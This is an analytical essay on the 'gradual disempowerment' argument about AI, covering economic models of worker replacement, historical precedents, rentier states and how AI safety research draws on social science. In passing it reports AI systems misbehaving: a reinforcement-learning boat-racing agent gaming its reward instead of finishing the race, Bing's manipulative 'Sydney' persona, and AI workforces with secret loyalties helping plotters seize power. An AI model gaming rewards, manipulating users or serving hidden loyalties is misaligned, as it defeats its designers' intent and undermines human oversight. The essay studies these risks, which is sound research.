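Other writers doubt that anyone could steer the technology. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) argues that millions of business decisions determine what a technology does to jobs, whatever the federal government plans. *Economists Being Economists*, a review of *Power and Progress* in Issues in Science and Technology, asks who the "we" are who supposedly make these choices. The economist Joshua Gans shares the goal of more equal outcomes but complains in *WTF is pro-worker AI?* that he still doesn't know what the term means.

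Two of the paper's own examples give Gans some support. One is an assistant that guides cleaners through their work, built with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. The other is the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two are technically very similar and differ in what their makers intend. They cannot say whether employers will eventually use the cleaners' assistant for control too. If the same software can be used to help workers or to control them, subsidizing a type of software is a weak remedy, and it matters more whether workers have a say in how their employer uses it.

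### Where the critics disagree

These critics could not easily campaign together. Chen tells people who care about present harms to resist the safety label. *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*, which builds on Lazar and Nelson, instead finds significant overlap between what those people and AI safety researchers want. It proposes research that would extend AI safety to cover social questions, which would need the alliance that Chen advises against.

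They disagree about the danger too. Jedlička, like Lazar and Nelson, accepts that advanced AI could do very great harm, and they want better ways of understanding or limiting it. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AI will soon outperform people at most work. They think it will be more useful as a collaborator than as a replacement, because it isn't reliable enough to be left alone. They cite Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology. Much of their policy depends on this forecast, because inventing new tasks would no longer create work for people if AI could do those tasks just as well.

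Acemoglu and Johnson differ from Jedlička even on organized opposition. They see strong unions as part of the solution, while Jedlička sees a mass movement against AI as an unpredictable event that might lead to regulation, repression or violence.

### What is left after the reply

Kulveit and colleagues can reply that they already recommend much of what these critics want. They propose mandatory human oversight, democratic reform, restrictions on AI systems owning assets, and taxes on AI revenue, with some of the money used to subsidize human participation in key sectors. These proposals answer the charge that they offer only technical fixes.

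It doesn't answer Jedlička, because he disputes the course of events, not the list of remedies. The omission he criticizes also affects what Kulveit and colleagues propose to measure. They would look for early signs of harmful feedback loops and ask whether democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes, but they don't suggest tracking strikes, protests or other resistance that might slow AI down. Someone using their indicators could see influence passing to AI and miss the opposition to it.

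The two groups also differ on what to do first. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule gives up, the more companies gain by evading it. They hope that fundamental research on aligning a whole civilization will lead to something more durable. If Acemoglu and colleagues are right about wasteful automation, some limits would give up no value and could be worth keeping permanently. But the owners in the invented example would still want to evade them, so the limits would need capable enforcers. The economists include government expertise among their nine directions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues say more about which rules to adopt than about who would enforce them.

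Kulveit and colleagues also object to relying on the state, which they call shifting the burden. A government that regulates culture to protect people from manipulative AI gains power over what its citizens read and hear. If the government later stops serving them, that power becomes a threat to them. They make the same point about living on state payments. The objection applies most to remedies that give officials more discretion over people's lives, and less to competition law or worker representation, which can create independent organizations able to oppose a company and, if necessary, the government.

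The reply is weakest on labor. Kulveit and colleagues mention that unions will lose leverage when AI can do their members' jobs, but strengthening unions is not among their remedies. The closest they come is recommending tools for "collective cooperation and bargaining." They might think it pointless to strengthen a form of power that is about to disappear, but its disappearance would also be a reason to use it soon. A union that can still stop production might win a legal limit on surveillance, or seats on a company's board, that would outlast the threat of a strike. On the strictest version of the dependence argument, employers and governments would take these gains back once they no longer needed the workers.

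## The case that AI is too new for past findings to apply

The critics argue largely from history. Jedlička cites the machine-breakers, and Acemoglu and Johnson cite the postwar unions. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can answer that those workers never faced a machine able to do every job, including those of the police and state officials. This is the novelty reply, the argument that AI differs too much from earlier technologies for past findings to apply. If it is correct, AI safety researchers could study the older work thoroughly and still have little reason to revise their conclusions.

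### What earlier machines left for people to do

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, describe two earlier waves of automation. Machines took over much physical labor in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and computers took over much routine data processing from the middle of the twentieth century. Each wave left large areas of work that only people could do. Some economists expect AI to be another such wave. Others think AI may replace people in every area as it approaches general human intelligence, which would leave displaced workers no other kind of work to move to. In slides for a February 2018 conference, *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Korinek and Stiglitz summed up the second view as "this would change everything", but added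 that "we are clearly not there yet".

Kulveit and colleagues extend the point beyond the economy. A person using a calculator still had to know which sum to do, but AI can increasingly choose the sum as well as do it. The printing press changed how ideas spread, but people still had to adopt them. This limited the damage a harmful idea could do, because a belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. That limit may no longer hold if AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on.

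Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a volatile and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. They say the harm was small and people did much of the spreading, so the case shows only that machines can help to preserve a pattern of behavior.

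The argument that AI is too new for past findings to apply is strongest when it concerns the historical record as a whole. Every society so far has needed people, so even the best comparison of a hundred countries includes no case of what AI might create, a society that can do without them.

### A model with a perfect substitute

Korinek and Stiglitz show what this would mean for wages with a simple model. An economy produces output Y from capital K and labor, and labor is the sum of human labor H and machine labor M:

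$$Y = F(K, H + M)$$

Because the model adds H and M, an employer doesn't care which does the work. That is what the economists mean by worker-replacing technology. More machine labor raises output, but it also makes labor more plentiful relative to capital, so wages fall and the owners of capital gain what existing workers lose.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that output is the square root of capital times labor, which gives labor half of all income.

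| | Capital | Human labor | Machine labor | Output | Total human pay | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the machines | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Machines arrive | 100 | 100 | 300 | 200 | 25 | 12.5% |
| Capital catches up | 400 | 100 | 300 | 400 | 50 | 12.5% |

Human pay halves at first, then recovers once investors have built enough capital for the machines to work with. By then, however, people earn an eighth of the income instead of half, and their share approaches zero as machines multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz remark that this would not be too bad for workers who care only about their absolute income. Kulveit and colleagues would call it relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy is for.

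Workers do worse if production also needs something that nobody can make more of, such as land, because real wages then eventually fall and landowners take the gains. However, a government can tax land without shrinking its supply, so it could in principle compensate everyone. Korinek and Stiglitz set aside whether it would, calling the politics an important and perhaps even more difficult question.

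Korinek and Stiglitz's model leaves questions that political science would have to answer. It also shows that someone can take full substitution seriously and still use earlier social science, since they reached these results by changing one assumption in ordinary economic theory and didn't need an example of an economy without workers.

### Three claims of novelty

People who call AI unprecedented may be making any of three claims, and each would undermine different findings.

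The most modest version of this case is that AI will have larger effects than earlier machines, by displacing more people or doing so faster. This mainly casts doubt on past estimates of how large the effects will be. Korinek and Stiglitz discuss an account that attributes the Great Depression to rapid progress in farming. Farms needed fewer workers, rural incomes fell, and rural families bought fewer goods from the cities. Many of these families could not borrow the money to move or retrain. The Second World War ended the slump partly because the government's war effort moved people to the cities and trained them for factory work. If AI displaced people faster, the resulting slump might be deeper, but it would still matter whether displaced workers could afford to move and retrain.

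A bolder claim is that AI will replace people in all roles at once. If so, this would undermine findings that depend on people having something else to offer. According to Kulveit and colleagues, workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century. An older economic theory suggests that a fall in this share partly corrects itself, because inventors then gain less from saving labor and more from saving capital, and change what they invent. Korinek and Stiglitz think this could limit inequality, but they warn that when machines are close to replacing workers altogether, the remaining wages may still be large enough to motivate inventors to complete the replacement. The correction could therefore fail when workers most need it. Full substitution would also undermine what historians have learned from strikes and mutinies, because these work by withdrawing labor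 that someone needs.

Finally, AI systems might make decisions and hold resources in pursuit of goals that no person chose. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that AI labor may become too fast and complex for people to supervise, and that some systems may effectively own themselves. If so, findings about how rulers and owners behave would be in doubt, because they describe human beings. The theory that Garfinkel borrowed, in which an elite weighs what it would lose by sharing power against the risk of revolt, would still apply to a human elite with an automated army but might not apply to an elite made up of AI systems.

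Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A state might need no workers and still have human rulers, or an AI system might pursue its own goals in an economy that still needs plenty of workers. Evidence for large effects is therefore not evidence for the other two claims. Someone who dismisses the idea of machines with their own goals also still has to address full substitution.

### When people change their response

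In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas explained how a reliable pattern can fail as soon as someone acts on it. He criticized the large statistical models that governments used to compare policies. Most of them implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment if it accepted higher inflation.

Lucas asked why inflation and output had moved together. A seller who sees the price of her own product rise can't tell at once whether customers want more of it or all prices are rising, so she produces more whenever prices rise faster than she expected. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If people expect 2 percent inflation and get 4, output rises by 1 percent. An economist who studied several such years would find that higher inflation reliably came with higher output. But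 if the government then kept inflation at 4 percent, people would come to expect it, and the extra output would disappear.

Even an economist who knew exactly how the economy worked before the policy would mispredict its effects, because the policy changed how the economy worked. Better data would not have solved this problem, and Lucas stressed that he was not complaining about errors in the estimates.

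The gradual disempowerment argument has the same form. According to the dependence argument, a government treats its citizens well because it needs them. If that need disappears, the good treatment may end, and a long record of it would be as poor a guide to the future as the old trade-off between inflation and unemployment.

Lucas's argument applies to AI only by analogy, because he was writing about changes in policy. He mentioned technological change only in a footnote, as a separate source of drift that forecasters could probably treat as random. Applying his argument to AI requires showing that AI would change how governments and employers make decisions, not only how much they can produce. The dependence argument is meant to show this, so the analogy cannot independently support it.

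Lucas still thought the past could teach us something. He thought short-term forecasts were good and would get better, largely because forecasters kept correcting for their recent errors. He also expected some features of an economy to stay fairly stable, at least among economies at a similar level of development, such as how easily goods can be stored and how willing people are to work more now and less later. Some of these features might stop being useful guides with AI, since people's willingness to work matters little if machines do the work. But a ruler's wish to stay in office might be a similarly stable feature of politics. Researchers could study past governments to learn how strong that wish is and what rulers do to satisfy it, then work out how the same rulers would behave if they needed fewer people.

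### Carrying a finding to a new setting

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, ask when researchers may apply a causal finding somewhere other than where they made it. In one of their examples, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the researchers can take the effect for each age group in Los Angeles and weight it by how common that group is in New York. The general formula is:

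$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The asterisk marks the new setting, and do(x) means that someone brings the cause about instead of observing it. The effect in the new setting is the average of the effects under each background condition z, weighted by how often z occurs there.

An invented example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose a sudden revenue windfall weakens a government's accountability in 10 percent of states with strong institutions and in 50 percent of states with weak ones. Researchers have studied a sample in which only 20 percent of the states were strong:

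0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 50% = 42%

They want to know what would happen in a group of countries where 80 percent are strong:

0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%

Applying the 42 percent figure directly would more than double the estimated danger. The two groups differ greatly, but the old findings still apply once they are weighted correctly.

The calculation needs a correction if AI changes the background conditions. Suppose AI weakened institutions in half of the strong states. Only 40 percent of the group would then be strong, and if the 10 and 50 percent still applied, the answer would be 34 percent. Pearl and Bareinboim describe a similar case in which a treatment alters a marker of disease before it affects the disease itself. Researchers then have to use the marker's frequencies after treatment. The older findings are still useful, but researchers must also find out how AI affects institutions.

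The novelty reply is that AI changes the 10 and 50 percent rates themselves. If so, the method fails. A state with strong courts may resist the temptations of a windfall partly because judges, soldiers and officials can refuse to cooperate. If machines filled those posts, the rates might rise to 40 and 70 percent, and the answer for a group with 80 percent strong states would be 46 percent. Someone who weighted the group correctly but kept the old rates would still get 18 percent.

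Another of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples suggests why the rates might change. Suppose the researchers in Los Angeles recorded people's language skills but not their age, and age determines the response. Skill then serves as a rough stand-in for age. If New Yorkers acquire the skill at a different age, a New Yorker and an Angeleno with the same score may respond quite differently. Strong institutions could similarly be a stand-in for how much a government needs its people. A country might keep the same courts and constitution after AI had removed that need. It would then behave unlike any country in the sample with the same institutional score.

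Researchers could investigate this by comparing past governments that had equally strong institutions but needed their people to different degrees. If the governments that needed their people less also treated them worse, that historical evidence would support the novelty reply.

Pearl and Bareinboim also remark that researchers would rather list threats to a finding than state the conditions under which it would carry over, because listing threats looks prudent and stating conditions invites criticism. "AI is different" is one such threat. To make it precise using their method, a researcher has to draw a diagram of causes and mark every mechanism that may work differently in the new setting. If every mechanism is marked, nothing carries over, so anyone who argues that AI is too new for past findings to apply has to say which mechanisms it would change.

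For full substitution, the defender can meet this demand fairly well by marking the mechanisms that run through posts now held by people. AI systems with their own goals are harder to fit in, because they would be new actors missing from the old diagram, and Pearl and Bareinboim mostly assume that the two settings share one diagram.

### Using the past selectively

Kulveit and colleagues rely on precedent themselves. They cite oil-funded rentier states to illustrate how a state grows more independent of its citizens, how AI revenue might affect democracy, and how governments might become less responsive as AI takes over government work. But a rentier state still has human soldiers and officials. If AI is too new for reassuring precedents to apply, it would seem too new for the rentier state precedent as well.

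They could defend some of the asymmetry, because bad outcomes under partial substitution are better evidence about full substitution than good outcomes are. If oil-funded governments treat people badly even though they still need soldiers and clerks, a government that needed nobody would have even less reason to treat people well. But if oil-funded governments treat people well, they might do so because they still need the soldiers and clerks, in which case the good treatment would be weak evidence about a government that needed neither.

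This defense works only if being needed protects people, which is the claim in dispute. It also doesn't justify skipping the research on rentier states, because the warning would lose its best example if oil revenue turned out not to make governments less accountable.

Someone might instead reject all precedents. That would be consistent, but it would remove the historical support, including Tilly's work on states, for the dependence argument, which holds that institutions serve people because societies need them. Comparing societies can show that this need, rather than law or religion, made institutions serve people only if the need varied. If it did, those differences are precedents, and critics may use them too. Without any precedents, defenders would have to argue from incentives alone, which can show that disempowerment is possible but not how likely it is.

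The argument that AI is too new for past findings to apply is also weaker for the period before AI fully replaces people in institutions. A ministry that has automated half its work still employs people who can leak documents, strike or refuse an order, and legislators can still pass laws. Findings about human institutions should apply reasonably well for as long as these people hold their posts, and how long that is depends on how quickly organizations adopt AI. What people do in this period may also determine which protections exist when it ends.

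Still, the transition could be a poor guide to what comes later. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model, based on work by Korinek and a co-author, in which wages rise and then collapse before machines can do everything. A decade of rising pay would therefore fit both their view and the view that AI is an ordinary technology. The behavior that older studies describe could also begin to change before AI arrives, because companies and students may stop investing in skills they expect it to replace.

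Scholars who draw on history often make weaker claims than those the novelty argument is meant to refute. Jedlička calls his analogies "mainly heuristic" and says that knowing how people have lived with past technologies can only partly help us understand AI. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) compare companies that now sell governments "sovereign" AI, which a country supposedly controls itself, with the American and British oil companies that won exclusive rights to land in the Middle East in the twentieth century. They argue that a "lens of newness" hides questions that the oil history raises, such as who really controls what the government has signed for. They also say where the comparison fails. Oil exists only in certain places, and the oil companies came to extract it, whereas AI companies present themselves as bringing the resource with them.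 Yew, Creasey and colleagues thus informally do what Pearl and Bareinboim ask for, which is to state what differs when claiming that something else stays the same.

### What would still hold

How much of the older research survives depends on how far substitution goes.

| Findings about | If AI replaces people in some roles | If AI replaces people in all roles |
|---|---|---|
| How displaced workers recover | Hold, though the numbers may change | Fail, because there is no other work |
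| What strikes and refused orders achieve | Hold where people still do essential work | Fail |
| What windfalls do to accountability | Hold after adjusting for institutions | Warnings carry over better than reassurances |
| How people use power that nobody can check | Hold | Hold while people are in charge |
| Who gains when land is scarce | Hold | Hold |

The last row might hold even if AI systems acted for themselves. Korinek and Stiglitz consider two versions of superhuman intelligence, one in which some people enhance themselves and one in which intelligent machines are entirely separate from people. In both, they expect the superior intelligence to command a growing share of scarce resources, and ordinary people to fall below what they need to live on unless someone intervenes. They admit this is speculative, but their reasoning rests on scarcity and productivity and, unlike most political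 science, doesn't require the winners to have human motives.

Past research on regulation may apply only in part. An agency that enforces rules against a fully automated company would still need information about what the company does and the legal power to stop it. Studies of how agencies get that information and power should remain useful, although studies of how they recruit and keep expert staff might not.

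The hardest finding to apply to AI is one a reader raised with Garfinkel, that democracies become fairly hard to overturn once established. If democracies last because citizens and leaders have come to believe in them, they could survive even when human workers and soldiers are no longer needed. If they last because officers and officials would refuse to help overthrow them, that protection ends when machines take those jobs. In every established democracy so far, people have both held these beliefs and done these jobs, so past cases can't easily show which explanation is right.

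## How much social science the field uses, and what changed when it did

Four recent studies have examined how isolated AI safety research is. None counts citations to political science or economics, so they offer only indirect evidence that the field neglects social science. Two compare safety with AI ethics, a neighboring field that studies present harms such as biased decisions and draws more on social theory.

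### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2026), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship, starting with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using lists of safety and ethics keywords and a language model that discarded irrelevant papers. They then built a network linking researchers who had written a paper together, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the sample.

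In this network, 83.1 percent of links join researchers from the same field, significantly more than chance would produce. Chains of at most five co-author links connect 16.9 percent of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels "safety" and "ethics" are shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that a few people connect the two fields, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4 percent after they shuffled the labels. Well-connected people lie on most paths in any network of this shape, so the figure is weak evidence about safety and ethics in particular. And 51 percent of the researchers in the network had published work that matched keywords from both fields, so the fields seem less sharply divided than the headline figure suggests.

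The sample leaves out journals and preprints, where much safety research appears. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship over citations because it shows direct collaboration, but they acknowledge that it measures social separation and can't show whether ideas travel between the fields.

### What the papers are about

The other three studies look at content. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers selected from a November 2023 search of two academic databases and from the references of eleven influential works. It sorts the papers into ten kinds of method, none of which is a social science method. About 30 percent of the papers developed and tested algorithms, 22.5 percent worked with simulated agents, and 3.9 percent were philosophical. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the field as a continuation of older safety engineering, a tradition that deals more with aircraft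 and power stations than with states. (Kasirzadeh also wrote the scenario of accumulating harms that Jedlička criticizes.)

The lack of a category for social science doesn't prove that nobody used it, because a paper that built a theory from economics could count as a "theoretical framework." The search also excluded online forums and ended more than a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared.

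*AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) comes closest to examining the use of social science. The three reviewers covered 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, found in the same two databases in September 2024, and at least two of them read each paper. They asked which economic, institutional and material conditions the papers discussed, and found that almost none discussed any. Most papers treated AI as a self-contained agent whose abilities simply keep growing. The reviewers also found a lack of work that used insights from the social sciences, though they based this judgment on close reading, not a count.

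Their search terms included "human extinction," "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI," which tend to find papers about runaway machines and miss papers about slow institutional change. They also concede that critics seem to publish outside the databases searched. Their review is therefore fairly good evidence that peer-reviewed work on runaway AI neglects social science, but weaker evidence about work on structural risk.

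*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) has the largest sample. It compares the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers collected up to July 2025. Software compared their vocabulary, and one of the two authors sorted every paper by the risks and remedies it discussed. Ethics papers often use participatory methods, in which the people a system affects help to design or assess it, but safety papers almost never do. Ethics papers also study the present effects of AI on workers in much more detail. Safety abstracts have become more like ethics abstracts over time, but this may be partly because AI writing tools are making all scientific prose more alike.

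The 2026 paper describes four ways researchers can handle the divide: attack the other side, ignore it, coexist with it while working separately, or practice "critical bridging," which means working together on shared problems while being open about remaining disagreements. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favor bridging. They warn that separate coexistence encourages researchers in one field to rediscover the other's concepts without citing them, which is the critics' complaint about AI safety and social science. But their data don't measure how often this happens. They also exclude "sociotechnical AI safety," the approach that tries to bring social science into the field, because they find it unclear what the term means in practice. This may have removed some of the safety papers most likely to use social science.

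### What the counts miss

Co-authorship matters for engagement with social science because researchers who never write with political scientists have fewer chances to hear their objections before publishing. But Garfinkel tested his expectations about democracy against economic theory without a co-author, and a co-author from another discipline may contribute little more than vocabulary.

Citations are closer to the ideas themselves, but counting them doesn't show how a researcher used the work. Kulveit and colleagues cite Paglayan, which would count as use of political science, although her article complicates the sentence it is cited to support. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) cites a paper on contracts and AI, along with works on moral philosophy, game theory and the price of a year of healthy life. The contracts paper would add one to the count whether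 the argument depended on it or only mentioned it in passing.

To see whether engaging with social science changed anything, we can roughly compare what researchers recommended before and after three attempts to bring it into AI safety.

### Rewards as incomplete contracts

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) is by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist. The paper starts from a common problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some actions more than others. The system can earn rewards without doing what its designers wanted. When OpenAI rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, for example, the system learned to circle and collect points, and never finished the race.

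Economists and lawyers have known for decades that nobody can write an employment contract covering every circumstance, because people can't foresee everything and some things are too costly to write down or impossible for a court to verify. Economists therefore study how to write good incomplete contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recommend that AI researchers likewise expect gaps in every reward and design for them, rather than treat each failure as a design error that a better reward would fix.

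One borrowed result, from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, concerns jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. As an invented example, suppose a teacher divides 40 hours between test practice and other teaching, and the benefit to pupils is the square root of the product of the two amounts of time. An even split gives a benefit of 20. If a bonus for test scores leads the teacher to spend 32 hours on test practice and 8 on other teaching, scores may rise, but the benefit falls to 16. The school might do better to pay a fixed salary. Similarly, the designers of a self-driving car might reward speed less than they could, so that the car doesn't neglect courtesy to other drivers, which is harder to measure.

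Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw their main recommendation from the work of legal scholars and the sociologist Mark Granovetter. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path, but a human worker whose contract doesn't mention the vase either will walk around it, because law, reputation and conscience fill the gap in the contract. Researchers had considered penalizing robots for any effect on their surroundings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think a robust solution will instead need AI that can consult a society's norms as a person does. They don't want designers to build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. For example, the boxes might contain urgently needed medical equipment, or the vase might be sacred.

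This changes the recommended research, at least on paper. Another idea that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics changes little more than the vocabulary. When a contract can't cover everything, economists advise giving ownership to the party whose decisions matter most where the contract is silent, which can mean selling the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield translate this as giving an AI system the true human utility function, which they acknowledge is already central to the alignment problem. Selling a firm works because the new owner can collect the profits, but nobody knows how to give an AI system a complete account of what people value.

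They do suggest, based on it, that designers might also reward a photo-tagging system for broader results, such as advertising revenue and the absence of bad publicity. This could worsen structural risk, because a system rewarded for a company's overall success would have the same incentives as the company, even where the company's interests conflict with the public's.

There is little sign that the contract paper changed the field's priorities. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) repeats the comparison between contracts and rewards, so the framing spread. Methods for learning rewards from human feedback became standard, but researchers had begun developing them before the contract paper, which cites some of them. The paper had a co-author from law and economics but little visible effect on priorities, which shows the limits of co-authorship as a measure.

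### Combining people's judgments

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Standard methods assume that everyone's judgments reflect one true reward, plus noise. If people want different things, the training combines their wishes by a rule that nobody openly chose.

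Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, point out that social choice theory has studied rules for combining preferences since the 1950s. Its best-known result is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a rule must make one person a dictator if it turns any set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and ranks any two options only by how people compare those two. Any rule that avoids a dictator therefore has to give up at least one of these three properties, and rules differ in which they give up.

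In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank three options. Four people rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. Three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner from these rankings.

| Rule | How it works | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second | C, with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20 |
| Instant runoff | Drop the option with the fewest first places and count again | A, by 12 to 11 over B |
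| Ranked pairs | Compare options in pairs and, if the majorities form a circle, ignore the narrowest | B |

Some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a person ranks it above another answer. This rule handles near-duplicates badly. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, so A wins 60 points to 40. Now add a slightly worse copy of B, which everyone ranks just below the original. A gets 120 points from its 60 supporters and none from the others. B gets 60 points from A's supporters and 80 from its own, so it wins with 140, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. This matters for chatbots because they often generate several nearly identical answers.

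People may also misreport their views. If two people rate an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves a 3, the average of their honest ratings is 5. The third person can pull it down to 4 by reporting a 0. Taking the median would remove the temptation, because it stays at 6 either way.

Before this work, developers usually pooled everyone's judgments. Conitzer and colleagues recommend asking a group of people to rank each set of answers, combining the rankings by an openly chosen rule, and then training on the result. They also want developers to consider who should be in the group, and suggest using methods for selecting citizens' assemblies. These recommendations depend on social choice theory, because without it disagreement looks like noise and there seems to be no need to choose a rule.

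Other researchers have followed this up. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) develops the theory further, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys results that identify when alignment methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule. Borrowing from social choice theory has therefore changed what some researchers work on, but these papers don't show that AI companies have changed how they train their products.

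Social choice theory had two advantages that most research on institutions lacks. Arrow's theorem is mathematics, so it holds for people rating chatbots as well as for voters, whereas a historical finding may no longer apply. The recommendation also adds just one step to an existing training process. But it concerns what an AI system should say when people disagree, and even a perfectly fair vote on a chatbot's answers would not reduce its owner's power.

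### Seizing power without soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how a small group might use AI to take over a state. Davidson's 2025 interview on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, begins with how people stage coups without AI. The paper's premise from ordinary politics is that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power," as a summary of the paper puts it. This is close to the dependence argument, applied to the seizure of power instead of decades of gradual change.

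If AI systems replaced soldiers and civil servants, someone plotting to seize power would need far fewer people to cooperate. Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. An AI workforce might be loyal only to an institution's leaders, it might have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, or a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

This changes the remedy, because a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous in a coup if it obeys the plotter, even though making AI more obedient seems a natural response to scenarios where it escapes human control. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that AI developers set and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties and share access to the best ones with several parties. They also want governments to oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

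An invented example shows why the number of AI suppliers might matter. Suppose a plotter needs ten military units, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If a single AI system with the same chance of refusing replaces all ten units, the plotter's chance of success rises to 90 percent. If the plotter instead needs systems from five independent suppliers, it falls to about 59 percent. In practice, soldiers watch each other and rival AI systems may share the same weaknesses, so neither set of refusals would be fully independent.

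The priorities in this case clearly differ from those of research on runaway AI, but it's less clear that social science is the reason. Someone could work out that dictators need soldiers without reading any research on coups, and Garfinkel had already made a similar point about automated armies. Detailed findings would better test whether social science changes the priorities. If studies of past coups showed that most officers join whichever side they expect to win, for example, keeping independent communications running during a crisis might deserve as much attention as the choice of AI suppliers.

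Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 2026 paper has since listed AI-assisted coups among the risks that safety researchers study. This is evidence that the field is interested in the danger, but not that anyone has adopted the remedies.

### Why successful cases are easier to find

Each of these attempts produced a work with the borrowed subject in its title, so it is easy to find. A safety researcher who spends a month reading about regulation and finds nothing useful is unlikely to publish a paper about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers make 20 attempts to use social science and 5 of them change a priority. If all 5 successes lead to a paper but only 3 of the 15 failures do, someone searching the literature will find 8 attempts and conclude that about 63 percent succeed, when the true rate is 25 percent.

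The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a researcher who reads some political science and drops a bad idea has changed a priority without leaving a record.

In all three cases, the borrowed work also gave safety researchers more to do, and none of it led them to think a danger less likely. The research on democratic backsliding that a reader recommended to Garfinkel might have led him to think so if he had pursued it. Three cases are too few to tell whether researchers are more willing to import findings that support their projects or social science contains few reassuring findings about AI.

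A fairer test would choose social science findings without knowing whether anyone had used them, then check how each one affects a recommendation. A reasonable way to start would be to check whether each social science work cited in *Gradual Disempowerment* supports the claim attached to it and, if it doesn't, whether any of the paper's proposals would have to change.

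## Whether states serve people because they need their taxes

The dependence argument covers labor, taxes and cooperation, and taxes are the easiest to study. Governments differ widely in how much of their income they take from citizens, and some oil states take very little. If people are safe mainly because the government needs their money, those states should be less accountable to their people than other governments. Political scientists have argued for decades about whether they are. AI writers who cite oil states as a warning rarely mention this debate.

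### What the theory predicts

Hussein Mahdavy described Iran as a rentier state in 1970, and the idea spread after Beblawi and Luciani published a book on it in 1987. A government with oil income can keep taxes low and spend freely on jobs, subsidies and favors. People who pay little and receive a lot have less reason to demand a say in government, and less tax to withhold if the government refuses. Kulveit and colleagues follow this account and add that oil money keeps elites and the army loyal.

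Drago and Laine (2025) base their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* on the comparison. They accept the dependence argument and predict that states and companies that get their income from AI would stop paying for schools, salaries and welfare. They suggest watching whether government budgets become more like Saudi Arabia's, where oil provides 75 percent of revenue. In the average rich country, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in 2022.

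But the theory Drago and Laine borrow doesn't clearly predict neglect. They themselves quote two political scientists, Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who point out that scholars disagree. Those in the tradition of Beblawi and Luciani expect oil-rich rulers to keep people quiet with generous welfare. Others expect rulers to keep the money for themselves and let public services deteriorate.

Rulers who can live on resource income instead of taxes have sometimes served their people and sometimes neglected them. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. The amount of oil money can't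 explain the difference. Eibl and Hertog think rulers spend on their people when they fear revolt.

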